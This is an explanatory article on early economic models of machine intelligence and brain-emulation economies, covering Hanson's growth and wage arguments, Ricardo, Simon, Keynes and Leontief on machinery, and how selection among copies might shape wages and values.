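# Early economic models of machine intelligence and brain-emulation economies

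## What the models ask, and the economics they use

Economic models of machine intelligence describe an economy in which machines can do people's jobs and factories can make as many of those machines as buyers want. Most of the early work came from one economist, Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who trained as a physicist and spent nine years in computer research at Lockheed and NASA. Between 1994 and 2016 he asked several times what would happen to wages, population and economic growth if factories could make workers as they make tools.

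Hanson argued that the number of workers would explode, pay would fall toward the cost of running a machine, and the economy would double in months or weeks instead of about fifteen years. He used textbook economics to reach these conclusions. His conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) starts from a competitive market with little regulation, because economists predict best when supply and demand determine outcomes. This assumption is a baseline, not a forecast of what governments will do, and anyone who expects states to ration the making of workers would change it first.

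### Why people are the bottleneck

Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise new workers. In the talk, Hanson gives the example of a worker with 1,000 machines, who produces little more than the same worker with 500. The extra machines stand idle or do things that hardly matter, because there is only one person to use them.

A *production function* puts numbers on this. It is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output, and the early models use a kind that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

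output = A × tools^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

Here A stands for the general level of technology, and "tools" (economists say "capital") means everything durable that helps people produce, from lathes to roads. Under this formula, each power equals that input's share of income. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

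If A is 100, one worker with one tool makes 100 units a year. Adding a second tool multiplies output by the cube root of two, a gain of 26 percent. Going from 500 tools to 1,000 also raises output by 26 percent, but it takes 500 more tools.

In a competitive market, each input earns its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it. A firm that pays workers less than they add to output will lose them to a firm that offers more. The table applies this rule to the invented economy, and its last row adds machine workers, which are machines that do jobs in place of humans.

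| People | Machine workers | Tools | Output | Pay per worker | Earnings per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 200 | 133 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 400 | 267 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 63 | 64 | 6,400 | 67 | 33 |

The first three rows show *diminishing returns*, meaning that each additional tool adds less output than the one before. With 64 times as many tools, output only quadruples, and each tool's earnings fall from 33 units to about 2. An economy that only added tools would therefore grow more and more slowly. Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), shows that under Cobb-Douglas this growth slows toward zero, though output never stops rising. Output does reach a ceiling if tools and workers depend on each other more tightly than the formula allows, as the estimates cited in the survey suggest they do.

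Rich economies have kept growing anyway, because technology has made workers more productive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the later version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that this productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Some machines have improved much faster. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, though nobody's productivity has risen by that factor.

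### Substitutes, complements and the wage

Two inputs are *complements* if more of one raises the value of the other, and *substitutes* if more of one lowers it. In the first three rows of the table, tools and workers are complements, and the worker's pay quadruples as the tools accumulate. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. It is zero for left and right shoes, which are useless apart, and one for the inputs of a Cobb-Douglas formula. It is infinite under *perfect substitution*, where buyers take whichever input is cheaper.

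The early models treat machine workers as perfect substitutes for human labor, so one person and 63 machine workers count as 64 workers. The last row of the table shows the effect. It has the same 64 tools as the row above, but output is sixteen times higher and the human earns a quarter as much.

The same machine can complement some workers and substitute for others. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is the mass-produced car of the 1920s, which machines largely assembled. It raised the wages of machinists and designers, because a better design was worth more when it was used in so many cars, and it lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson judges that the gains to complementary workers have so far outweighed the losses. Computers still mostly fit that pattern. As Jones (2026) remarks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, they can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but a human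 has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

Suppose machines can do the deciding too, and a machine worker costs as much to make as a tool. In the third row a worker earns 267 units and a tool about 2, so investors stop making tools and make workers. Even in the last row a worker earns more than a tool, so investors keep making workers until there are two for every tool, at which point each worker and each tool earns 53. The human also earns 53, since no employer will pay a person more than it pays for a machine that does the same job. If machine workers cost half as much to make as tools, pay falls to 42.

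So the wage drops a long way, but something else would have to push it down to bare upkeep. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the natives, and doubling all inputs doubles output, wages return to their old level once the supply of tools has caught up with the larger workforce.

One candidate is a *fixed factor*, an input such as land that investment cannot increase. If land has a power of 0.1 in the formula, and the powers of tools and workers are cut to 0.3 and 0.6, a 1,024-fold increase in both tools and workers raises output only 512-fold, and pay halves. A fixed factor lowers pay slowly. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5 percent, and even at 5 percent, tools and workers would have to increase about a millionfold to halve the wage.

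In Hanson's formal growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computer prices halve every two years. Once machines compete with people for jobs, wages fall rapidly along with those prices.

The floor on wages is the *subsistence wage*, the lowest pay that covers a worker's upkeep. For a human, that means food and shelter. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson lists a machine worker's expenses as rent for a very small body and the little space it occupies, occasional repairs, electricity, cooling and a network connection. A machine could cover these with pay too low to keep a person alive.

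A *Malthusian outcome* is one in which a population grows until pay per worker is close to subsistence. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who described the process for humans in 1798. Human pay has risen over the last few centuries because output has grown faster than the number of people. New human workers must grow up and be trained, and many parents choose small families. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) pointed out that copies, which need neither childhood nor training, could multiply as fast as factories could build them and backers could pay for them. Malthusian reasoning might then apply again.

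### Growth rates and doubling times

Machine workers also change how an economy can grow. Doubling the tools and machine workers in the last row of the table very nearly doubles output, because the single human now barely affects the total. An economy that reinvests a constant share of its output can then keep growing at a constant rate without new technology, until land or some other fixed factor starts to limit growth. The growth rate depends on how many new machines the existing ones can build in a year.

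Economists usually state growth as a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two) by this rate gives the *doubling time*. With inputs that Hanson calls conservative, Hanson's formal model gives world growth rates of 4.3 percent a year without machine workers and 45 percent with them. Output doubles in 16 years at the first rate and in about 18 months at the second. The 2012 talk mentioned much faster growth, with the economy doubling every month or week. Doubling every month would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year, while doubling every 18 months would raise it by less than 60 percent. The faster figures are based in large part on Hanson's reading of past accelerations in world history, and they need a separate defense.

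### What a brain emulation is

Nothing so far depends on how the machine worker works internally. The design Hanson wrote about in most detail is the *brain emulation*, a computer model of a particular scanned brain that behaves as that brain would. Older texts use the word "upload", and Hanson (2016) shortens "emulation" to "em" in *The Age of Em*.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson says that an emulation needs three things. The first is a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. The second is a good model of how every type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its own state changes in the process. The third is a computer large and fast enough to run all the cell models together, connected in the same way as the cells in the scanned brain.

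The usual technical reference is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. Participants mostly expected that a model would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons and perhaps the chemistry inside them, and that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds the recording of activity in living brains as a separate required capability, because a wiring diagram does not show how its neurons behave.

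If the idea is right, emulation doesn't require a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. This assumption could be wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulation requires a level of detail, between atoms and the whole brain, below which the modeler can safely ignore what happens. If there is no such level, emulation may be infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details matter.

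Other routes to machine intelligence don't start with a brain. Programmers can try to write an intelligent system from scratch, which requires them to understand what they are building, or they can train one. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons 2025) explains that a large language model begins with random settings, which an algorithm adjusts whenever the model predicts the next words incorrectly. The trained model may write very much like a person while working quite differently inside.

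Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches outward behavior, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the inner causes of that behavior. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

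In Hanson's account, the population explosion and the fall in wages would follow from any machine that factories can make and that can take over most human jobs. Emulation allows more specific conclusions, because emulations would remember human lives and would fall in love, argue and gossip. Hanson also assumes that nobody can separate the parts of an early emulation, for example to sell the musical part of a mind on its own. The further premise that emulations would arrive before other kinds of capable AI is disputed.

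### The main works

- **1994:** *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson's essay on how copying would multiply workers and lower their pay.
- **1998:** Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a reading of economic history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate.
- **1998:** Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), the first version of the formal growth model.
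- **2001:** *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the fuller version, which later economists cite.
- **2008:** *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's case for a general readership of engineers.
- **2008:** *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap.
- **2016:** *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book-length portrait of an emulation economy, with an enlarged paperback in 2018.

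These works mostly leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Hanson said in a 2012 talk that he would skip both questions, and the Oxford workshop avoided them too. This is reasonable enough when studying wages and growth, because an employer pays for work, and an emulation that behaves like the original does the same work whether or not it feels anything.

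The questions of identity and consciousness still matter to the economics. People's views on identity affect how willingly they would let someone copy them, or let a copy end when its task is done, and so affect the supply of cheap workers. Consciousness bears on whom to count when measuring output per head. In the invented economy, adding 63 machine workers to one person and 64 tools raises total output from 400 units to 6,400. Output per head falls from 400 to 100 if the machines count as people, and rises to 6,400 if they do not.

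## Machines as replacements for workers in economic thought before 2000

Economists argued over whether machines could leave workers as a class worse off long before anyone built a computer. David Ricardo, a leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, at first believed that a capitalist who needed fewer workers to make stockings would still have the money that used to pay them, and would spend it on employing people to make something else. He withdrew this view in 1821 in a new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Workers often thought that machinery harmed them, and Ricardo now wrote that their opinion "is not founded on prejudice and error".

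### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo's example is a farmer who also makes the other goods workers live on. The farmer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessaries, which go to the workers as wages over the year. The workers produce £15,000 of new food and necessaries. The farmer consumes £2,000 of this, a profit of 10 percent, and begins the next year with the same capital. One year, the farmer puts half the workers to work building a machine.

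| | Before | Building year | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | under construction | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The farmer still has £20,000 of capital and makes £2,000 a year afterwards. But £7,500 that used to pay wages is now invested in equipment, and the farm can employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo thought his earlier mistake had been to confuse the *net produce*, the profit and rent that owners care about, with the *gross produce*, which also includes wages and is what workers live on. The gross produce can shrink while the net produce holds steady or grows.

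The example needs assumptions that Ricardo did not state. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found that his exact numbers work if the machine is useful only on land better than the worst land in cultivation. The worst land then still sets the rate of profit, and landlords collect the gain from the machine as higher rent. If the extra rent is at least £8,250 a year and landlords spend it on goods that labor alone produces, the new jobs make up for all those the machine destroyed.

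Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. His example assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought real inventions arrived gradually and were mostly funded by new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let owners save more, so that the fund for wages would soon exceed its old level. His example therefore shows that machinery can hurt workers, though perhaps only for a time.

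### A replacement that eats

Later in the chapter Ricardo describes replacing workers with horses, which have running costs of their own. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could keep horses instead, and that using the horses would yield a larger crop.

In an invented example, a hundred men raise 150 units of food a year and eat one unit each, which leaves the farmer 50. If horses replace fifty of the men, the crop rises to 160 units, of which the remaining men eat 50, the horses eat 50 and the farmer keeps 60. The farmer is richer, but half the men have lost their livelihoods, and the total income of the people on the farm has fallen from 150 units to 110.

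Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, showed that Ricardo was right that machinery can reduce both wages and total output. He was arguing against Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who had written on Ricardo's machinery chapter in 1923. According to Samuelson, Wicksell believed that an invention worth adopting could not lower total output in an efficient economy. The idea is appealing because dismissed workers can accept lower pay elsewhere, and what they produce there adds to total output.

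Samuelson refuted it with an example about robots. He also worked through Ricardo's assumption that the number of workers adjusts until the wage returns to subsistence. When the wage falls below that level, the population shrinks. Rent and interest rise, but total wages fall by more, so output falls.

Like Malthus's reasoning, the assumption that population adjusts fits machine workers better than it fits people in rich countries. Hanson cites Ricardo and Samuelson in the first sentence of the paper presenting his formal model, but the population that adjusts in his model consists of machines.

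### Simon's case for rising wages

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that computers would soon "be able to do anything a man can do". He still forecast that productivity would keep rising but would not greatly accelerate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) quotes both predictions.

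Simon's argument about wages, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs from the book, concerns an economy with a single good that people can either consume or save as capital. Competition keeps the price of the good equal to its cost:

hours of labor × wage + capital × (1 + interest rate) = price

Suppose a crate of goods sells for $100, and making it takes nine hours of labor and uses up $50 of capital. At 10 percent interest, the capital costs $55. That leaves $45 for wages, or $5 an hour. The table compares this method with others, again using invented numbers.

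| Method | Hours | Capital | Interest | Cost of capital | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | $50 | 10% | $55 | $5.00 |
| Less labor | 5 | $50 | 10% | $55 | $9.00 |
| Less capital | 9 | $40 | 10% | $44 | $6.22 |
| Much less labor, more capital | 1 | $80 | 10% | $88 | $12.00 |
| The same, with dearer capital | 1 | $80 | 19% | $95.20 | $4.80 |

The first firm to use a cheaper method makes an extra profit. Rivals copy the method and bid for workers and capital until that profit is gone. If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, the whole gain must go to wages, even when the invention saves capital rather than labor. Simon expected the rate to stay roughly constant because people save more whenever it rises above the return they require, which left labor as the only input in fixed supply.

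The last row shows the exception that Simon allowed, in which an invention can lower wages if it requires so much more capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rises sharply. Digitopoly reports that Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered Simon's result in 2019 in a more general form, with several goods and several types of worker, some of whom can lose. Ben Moll replied there that he and two colleagues could overturn the result by assuming that capital is less than perfectly responsive to interest.

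Simon then argued that capital's share of national income would stay nearly constant, so that "almost all the increased productivity will go to labor". Nordhaus calls this step mistaken. Capital's share can change even when the interest rate is constant. In the fourth row of the table, interest is still 10 percent and the wage has more than doubled. But after the firm replaces the capital it used up, $20 of income remains from each crate, and workers get $12 of it. With the original method, they got $45 out of $50. Their share has dropped from 90 percent to 60 because each crate now needs more capital, and every dollar of capital earns interest.

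A more serious difficulty arises if computers can do anything a person can. A method could then turn $80 of capital into $100 of goods with no labor. Firms using it hire nobody, so competition between them cannot raise wages. The owners earn 25 percent however much they save, because using more capital does not require more workers. A firm that still uses the original method also has to pay 25 percent on its $50, which leaves $37.50 for nine hours of work, so wages fall to $4.17 an hour. An economy that reinvested all its earnings could grow by 25 percent a year.

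Simon's two beliefs are therefore hard to reconcile. The steady interest rate depends on labor being scarce, and labor would not be scarce if machines could do all of it. Nordhaus likewise thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do everything people do.

Simon may have had another reason to expect that people would keep working. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds a principle of comparative advantage in Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. On this principle, people and machines each do the work at which they are relatively best, even if machines are better at everything. This leaves work for people but doesn't determine their wages, which the cost of a competing machine would still limit.

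### Living without wages

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes described "technological unemployment" as a new disease that arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He predicted that within a century, living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher and people would satisfy their absolute needs, those they feel regardless of what their neighbors have. They could then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

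Hanson lists Keynes among the economists who forecast that machines would eventually substitute for most human labor, but this is a generous reading. In Keynes's essay, people work less because they have enough, and he does not explain how someone whose labor nobody wanted to buy would get a share of the wealth.

Simon dismissed the worry that the economy would produce more than people wanted to buy. The economist Robert Heilbroner, reviewing his book in 1966, focused on its prediction that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in the dollars of the time, soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that Heilbroner kept doubling the figure until it reached $224,000 a century later, and found it hard to believe that demand would not hit a ceiling first. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical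 change, and that people could be trusted to find reasonable ways of spending $112,000. He wrote that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity.

Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate, thought the problem was who would receive the income. In a 1982 Scientific American article, which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes, he imagined humanity suddenly back in Paradise, with every good provided and no work to do. He wrote that without new income policies "everyone would starve in Paradise", because nobody would earn a wage.

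Earlier machines had replaced muscle, which had raised the value of the people who guided them. Leontief saw computers taking over the guiding as well. He argued that any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced, and that human labor would become less important, as horses did when farmers bought tractors. He made this argument in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), and the website Fabius Maximus (2015) has reprinted the chapter.

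Leontief thought that cutting wages could delay the replacement of workers by machines, but only for a while. He compared this to a farmer putting off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. Tractors kept improving, while horses still needed a minimum of food, and wages too can fall only so far. This is close to the idea that machines have a lower subsistence wage than people, though Leontief expected the result to be unemployment. Simon had also written about horses, and noted that their numbers fell soon after demand for them did, which need not happen with people.

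Leontief did not want the market to decide the fate of workers as it had for horses. He had already written in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses," since they can reason and vote. He proposed shorter working hours combined with income transfers. The average week of American manufacturing workers had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s while their pay rose, but then it stopped falling. Raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours would only lead employers to buy machines faster, so the extra income had to come from outside the labor market.

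Leontief took a prosperous Iowa farm family as his model. Over fifty years the family's earnings from labor had perhaps fallen, but its income from machinery had risen by more than enough to compensate. Conversable Economist points out that this example omits the people who left farming, which employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers at the start of those fifty years and 2 or 3 percent at the end. Roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbors had therefore left the land. They found other work, and the steadily rising unemployment that Leontief feared did not arrive in the decades after he wrote, although inequality did increase.

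The history of farm horses is less reassuring than those decades might suggest. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. Tractor sellers had claimed in a 1915 booklet that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs, but tractors improved until they could do those jobs too. Unlike horses, people have so far kept moving into new tasks that machines could not do, and the analogy fails as long as such tasks remain. Leontief himself thought creative imagination was the one faculty machines could not replace.

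Researchers in computing and robotics were more willing to predict full replacement. Hanson cites Nils Nilsson, who wrote about employment and income in the mid-1980s, for the view that computers would at first complement human labor and later substitute for most of it. According to Elon University's summary of a 1995 Wired article, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to be as smart as people by 2040. To support everyone after workers were replaced, he proposed taxing corporations and paying the money out as lifetime social security.

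### Machines without an economy

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

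Good's argument is about invention and includes no prices or wages. It would hold even if there were only one machine and nobody ever copied or hired it. It also doesn't specify how much harder each improvement is than the last, or how much equipment and time each one takes. Good thought the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. Brain emulation is supposed to avoid much of that requirement.

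The only price in Moravec's forecasts is the price of computing. He estimates how much computation a brain performs and extends the trend in computer costs until a cheap machine can match it. Nordhaus puts the brain at around 10^18 operations a second and finds that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. At that pace, a brain's worth of computing that costs $1 billion would cost about $1,000 eighteen years later, and a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would move the forecast date by only about three years. Hanson cites Moravec for a date of roughly 2025.

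The weak point is the assumption that machines will be intelligent once the hardware is powerful enough. Hanson describes 2025 as a favorite date among those who believe that hardware is the limiting factor, and Nordhaus warns that computing speed does not translate easily into human intelligence. Even a correct date would be of little help in predicting the labor market, because employers would compare a machine's full cost with a worker's pay, and that pay would itself change as more machines arrived.

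Hanson wrote in 2001 that economists seemed to have done very little research on the consequences of machine intelligence, apart from disputes over whether machines complement or replace human labor. Earlier work did contain parts of an answer. In Ricardo's example, a horse consumed the food that had supported the man it replaced, but the farmer bought only enough horses for one farm. In Simon's analysis, investors added capital whenever returns were high, but the capital always needed workers. In Leontief's comparison, tractors improved every year, but he did not work out how many tractors people would build or how this would affect growth.

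A model that joins these parts must let people spend some of the economy's output on making machine workers, and must account for investors' losses as newer machines become cheaper. It would then have to calculate the wage, the number of machine workers and the growth rate together.

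## Why copyable workers would multiply until wages fall: the 1994 argument

Ricardo's farmer could replace men with horses without needing the horses' consent. A brain emulation, however, would remember being a person and might refuse to let anyone copy it, especially if each new copy earned less than the last. Hanson therefore had to explain why emulations would keep multiplying while their pay fell.

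Hanson (1990) sketched an answer in *Down and Out in Nanoland*, a message sent to an online forum on nanotechnology at the end of that year. He argued that "most people may be living near the edge of poverty" once they can copy their minds. A million minds with half a billion digging machines would mine an asteroid better than one mind with a billion machines, so investors would put most of their money into copies. People who avoided copying could still live very well, but they would own a shrinking share of the economy. Hanson ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

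The 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, develops the idea without equations. Hanson relies on five premises:

1. Copying is fast and produces a trained adult who can start work at once.
2. A copy can pay for itself. Lenders advance the price of its computer, and the copy repays them out of its wages.
3. Each emulation has a minimum expected income at which it will agree to a copy.
4. In every trade, at least a few capable emulations have a low minimum, and there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay up.
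5. Nobody effectively prevents copying.

If all five premises hold, pay in each trade falls to the lowest wage that any capable emulation will accept. Hanson still relied on the fourth premise in *The Age of Em*. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing.

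### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, while the copy would start with none of these. The lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy could start out owing money for its own computer and still be glad to exist.

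The following numbers are invented. A copy borrows $20,000 at 8 percent interest to buy its computer and repays the loan over five years. By then the computer has worn out, and the copy must borrow again. The repayments are about $5,000 a year. Electricity, cooling, space and repairs cost another $3,000, so the subsistence wage is about $8,000 a year.

There are two kinds of emulated lawyer. Ann agrees to be copied only if the copy will have $30,000 a year left after these costs, while Beth requires only $2,000. The profession begins with 1,000 human lawyers who earn $100,000 each, and pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

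| Contract lawyers | Yearly pay | Left after loan and upkeep | Who accepts this pay for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $92,000 | Ann and Beth |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $42,000 | Ann and Beth |
| 16,000 | $25,000 | $17,000 | Beth |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | Beth, only just |
| 156,250 | $8,000 | $0 | nobody |

Copying stops when there are 100,000 lawyers, each earning $10,000. Ann stops agreeing to be copied when pay falls to $38,000, at just under 7,000 lawyers, and every lawyer added after that is a copy of Beth. If Ann foresees the fall in pay, she refuses from the start, because she cares about what a copy will earn over its whole life, not only in its first year. Her refusal changes who fills the jobs but not the final level of pay. The trade ends up with a hundred times as many lawyers and ten times the total pay, but a human who can't live on $10,000 has to leave it.

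Hanson extends the argument to trades in which no emulation has any training. A copy could borrow the cost of learning the trade, and the family of copies made from it would share that cost. In an interview with Gizmodo, he gave a formula for the wage:

wage = cost of running the computer + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete

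Training a lawyer for $1 million adds only $10 to the cost of each copy if 100,000 copies are made. Rare skills would therefore earn little extra, because copying would make them common. In a passage on Econlib, Hanson infers that an emulation economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today's economy does, because lawyers would no longer be more expensive than janitors.

The second premise requires lenders to trust the copies. Hanson suggests lenders could refuse loans to any copy whose family has deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. Both arrangements hold relatives responsible for one another's debts, and he notes that the law would have to allow this.

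### How selection would change values

In the table, pay stops falling $2,000 above subsistence because nobody capable wants to be copied on worse terms. Hanson calls this a values limit. Pay reaches a subsistence limit when a further cut in copies' living standards would reduce their output so much that they could not afford even the lower standard. He thought that few people today who would make productive emulations would work at subsistence pay, so if values stayed fixed, pay would stop falling before it reached subsistence.

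Hanson did not expect the typical worker's values to stay fixed. Once pay is below $38,000, Beths multiply and Anns do not, so the typical lawyer comes to accept low pay although no individual has changed her mind. Lenders would speed this up. Someone who is content with little is more likely to repay a loan, so lenders would look for a Cora who accepts $500 above costs, and pay would drop to $8,500. After that, values could change only as fast as individuals change with age or under hardship. He thought copies might still vary a good deal, because someone with a million near-duplicates would try hard to be different.

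"Low pay" here means low pay for a given amount of work. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts a year as Beth can charge less per contract than she does and still earn more.

Human values could in principle evolve in the same way. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that had averaged nine children per family for a century, and the worry that such minorities will eventually make up most of the population. But incomes have been rising for only about a dozen human generations, and children do not reliably share their parents' values. Values would evolve faster among copies, because each copy starts with all the values of the original and a new generation takes only as long as it takes to build a computer.

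Hanson expected selection over many generations to favor the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their wealth and reinvest it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thrifty lineage holds 1 percent of all wealth and doubles it every year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 50 percent a year. The thrifty lineage holds 15 percent of all wealth after ten years, 76 percent after twenty and 98 percent after thirty. The others are far richer than when they started, but there are too few of them to hold wages up.

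For the same reason, Hanson did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself just because it liked having copies would be numerous for a while and then run short of money. One that gave up rest until its work suffered would also fall behind. Spending on "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity would disappear. Raising children would probably be one of these frills, since adult copies could supply new perspectives more cheaply.

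Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might have a small chance of earning a great deal and a large chance of going bankrupt and losing the computer it ran on. Many people would refuse those odds. Others would see the loss as little worse than forgetting a party where they were drunk, and Hanson expected their attitude to spread.

### The source in population economics

Hanson took the idea of selected values from Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990). They modeled an economy in which population adjusts to resources and natural selection acts on what people want. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that are best for leaving descendants, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also save as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own.

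This way of saving follows the "golden rule", the saving rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations (Collins, 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). In a Cobb-Douglas economy where the exponent on tools is one-third, the rule is to save a third of output. People who save less leave their descendants too few tools, while people who save more leave them so many that maintaining the extra tools uses up more than the extra output.

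Real people do not fit the model well. Collins points out that Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. One possible reason is that humans reproduce sexually, which Hansson and Stuart left out of their model. Rogers included it in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). A child carries half of a parent's genes, so in a population of constant size, selection favors giving up one unit of consumption only if the child later gains at least two. Rogers calculated that this implies a long-run interest rate of about 2 percent a year.

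A copy carries everything the original does, so the factor of two disappears. A model of emulations can therefore leave out sex, although that omission would be a defect in a model of people. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, drew a similar conclusion from work by economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors who are as patient as possible and averse to risk. This risk aversion is compatible with the casual attitude to death, because a lineage loses little when one copy dies but would be badly harmed by losing most of its wealth.

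An equilibrium shows where selection leads but not how long it takes to get there. Hanson has since relied less on selection. In a reply to a review of *The Age of Em*, he wrote that he considers possible changes in values but does not assume them, and that most of those he considers come from changes in income. Wages can fall to Beth's $10,000 without any change in values, as long as people like Beth already exist. A further fall toward $8,000 does require such a change, unless lenders can find someone like Cora among the people already available.

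### Agreements to hold pay up

Copies of one person might find it easy to act together. If Beth's family were the only one willing to work for less than Ann, and it decided jointly how many copies to make, it would do best to stop at 25,000 lawyers earning $20,000 each. That is twice the competitive wage, but 80 percent less than human lawyers earned at the start. Hanson anticipated this in 1994, noting in a footnote that the argument needs enough willing emulations to prevent a conspiracy. He also expected some families to limit their numbers to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge more than a copy costs them.

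In a July 2000 mailing-list post, Hanson wrote that the first firm to make emulations might own intellectual property that let it keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found substitutes.

It is less clear whether a family could stop its own members from accepting lower wages. In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader argued that a copy facing deletion would accept any wage that kept it running, so a single defector would ruin the agreement. Hanson replied that a family pays for its members' training and marketing in return for part of their wages, under contracts that can stop them from accepting less, and that families without such contracts would go bankrupt. The reader had also asked who would enforce a contract that requires someone to choose deletion over low pay, and Hanson's point about bankruptcy does not answer that question. If the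 reader is right about defectors, pay falls further than Hanson predicted.

Hanson's argument works only if agreements hold within families and mostly fail between them. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft for the 2018 paperback, he estimated that the best person in the world at a task is a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best. If a rival family will work for $10,000, Beth's family can charge at most about $10,300. He allowed that the top few families might partly coordinate, which would raise that limit.

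The programmer Hal Finney (2000) raised a different objection in *Re: Upload Economics*. Hanson had written that copies who become poorer have shown by their choices that they prefer it. Finney replied that every emulation might prefer having a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to having a million copies earning a thousand. Yet each could still rationally decide to make one more copy, because most of the harm from lower wages falls on the others.

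Hanson answered within the hour that lower pay for competitors is not a net loss, because whoever buys their work gains. In the lawyer example, if competition cuts pay from $20,000 to $10,000, the 25,000 existing lawyers lose a total of $250 million a year. Their clients save that $250 million and gain another $250 million from work that was too expensive before. The clients could fully compensate the lawyers and still be better off.

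But Finney is right about what the copies would prefer if nobody compensates them. In another post two days later, Hanson acknowledged that such transfers are usually not arranged, and recommended that people protect themselves by owning a wide range of assets.

### Bans, taxes and minimum wages

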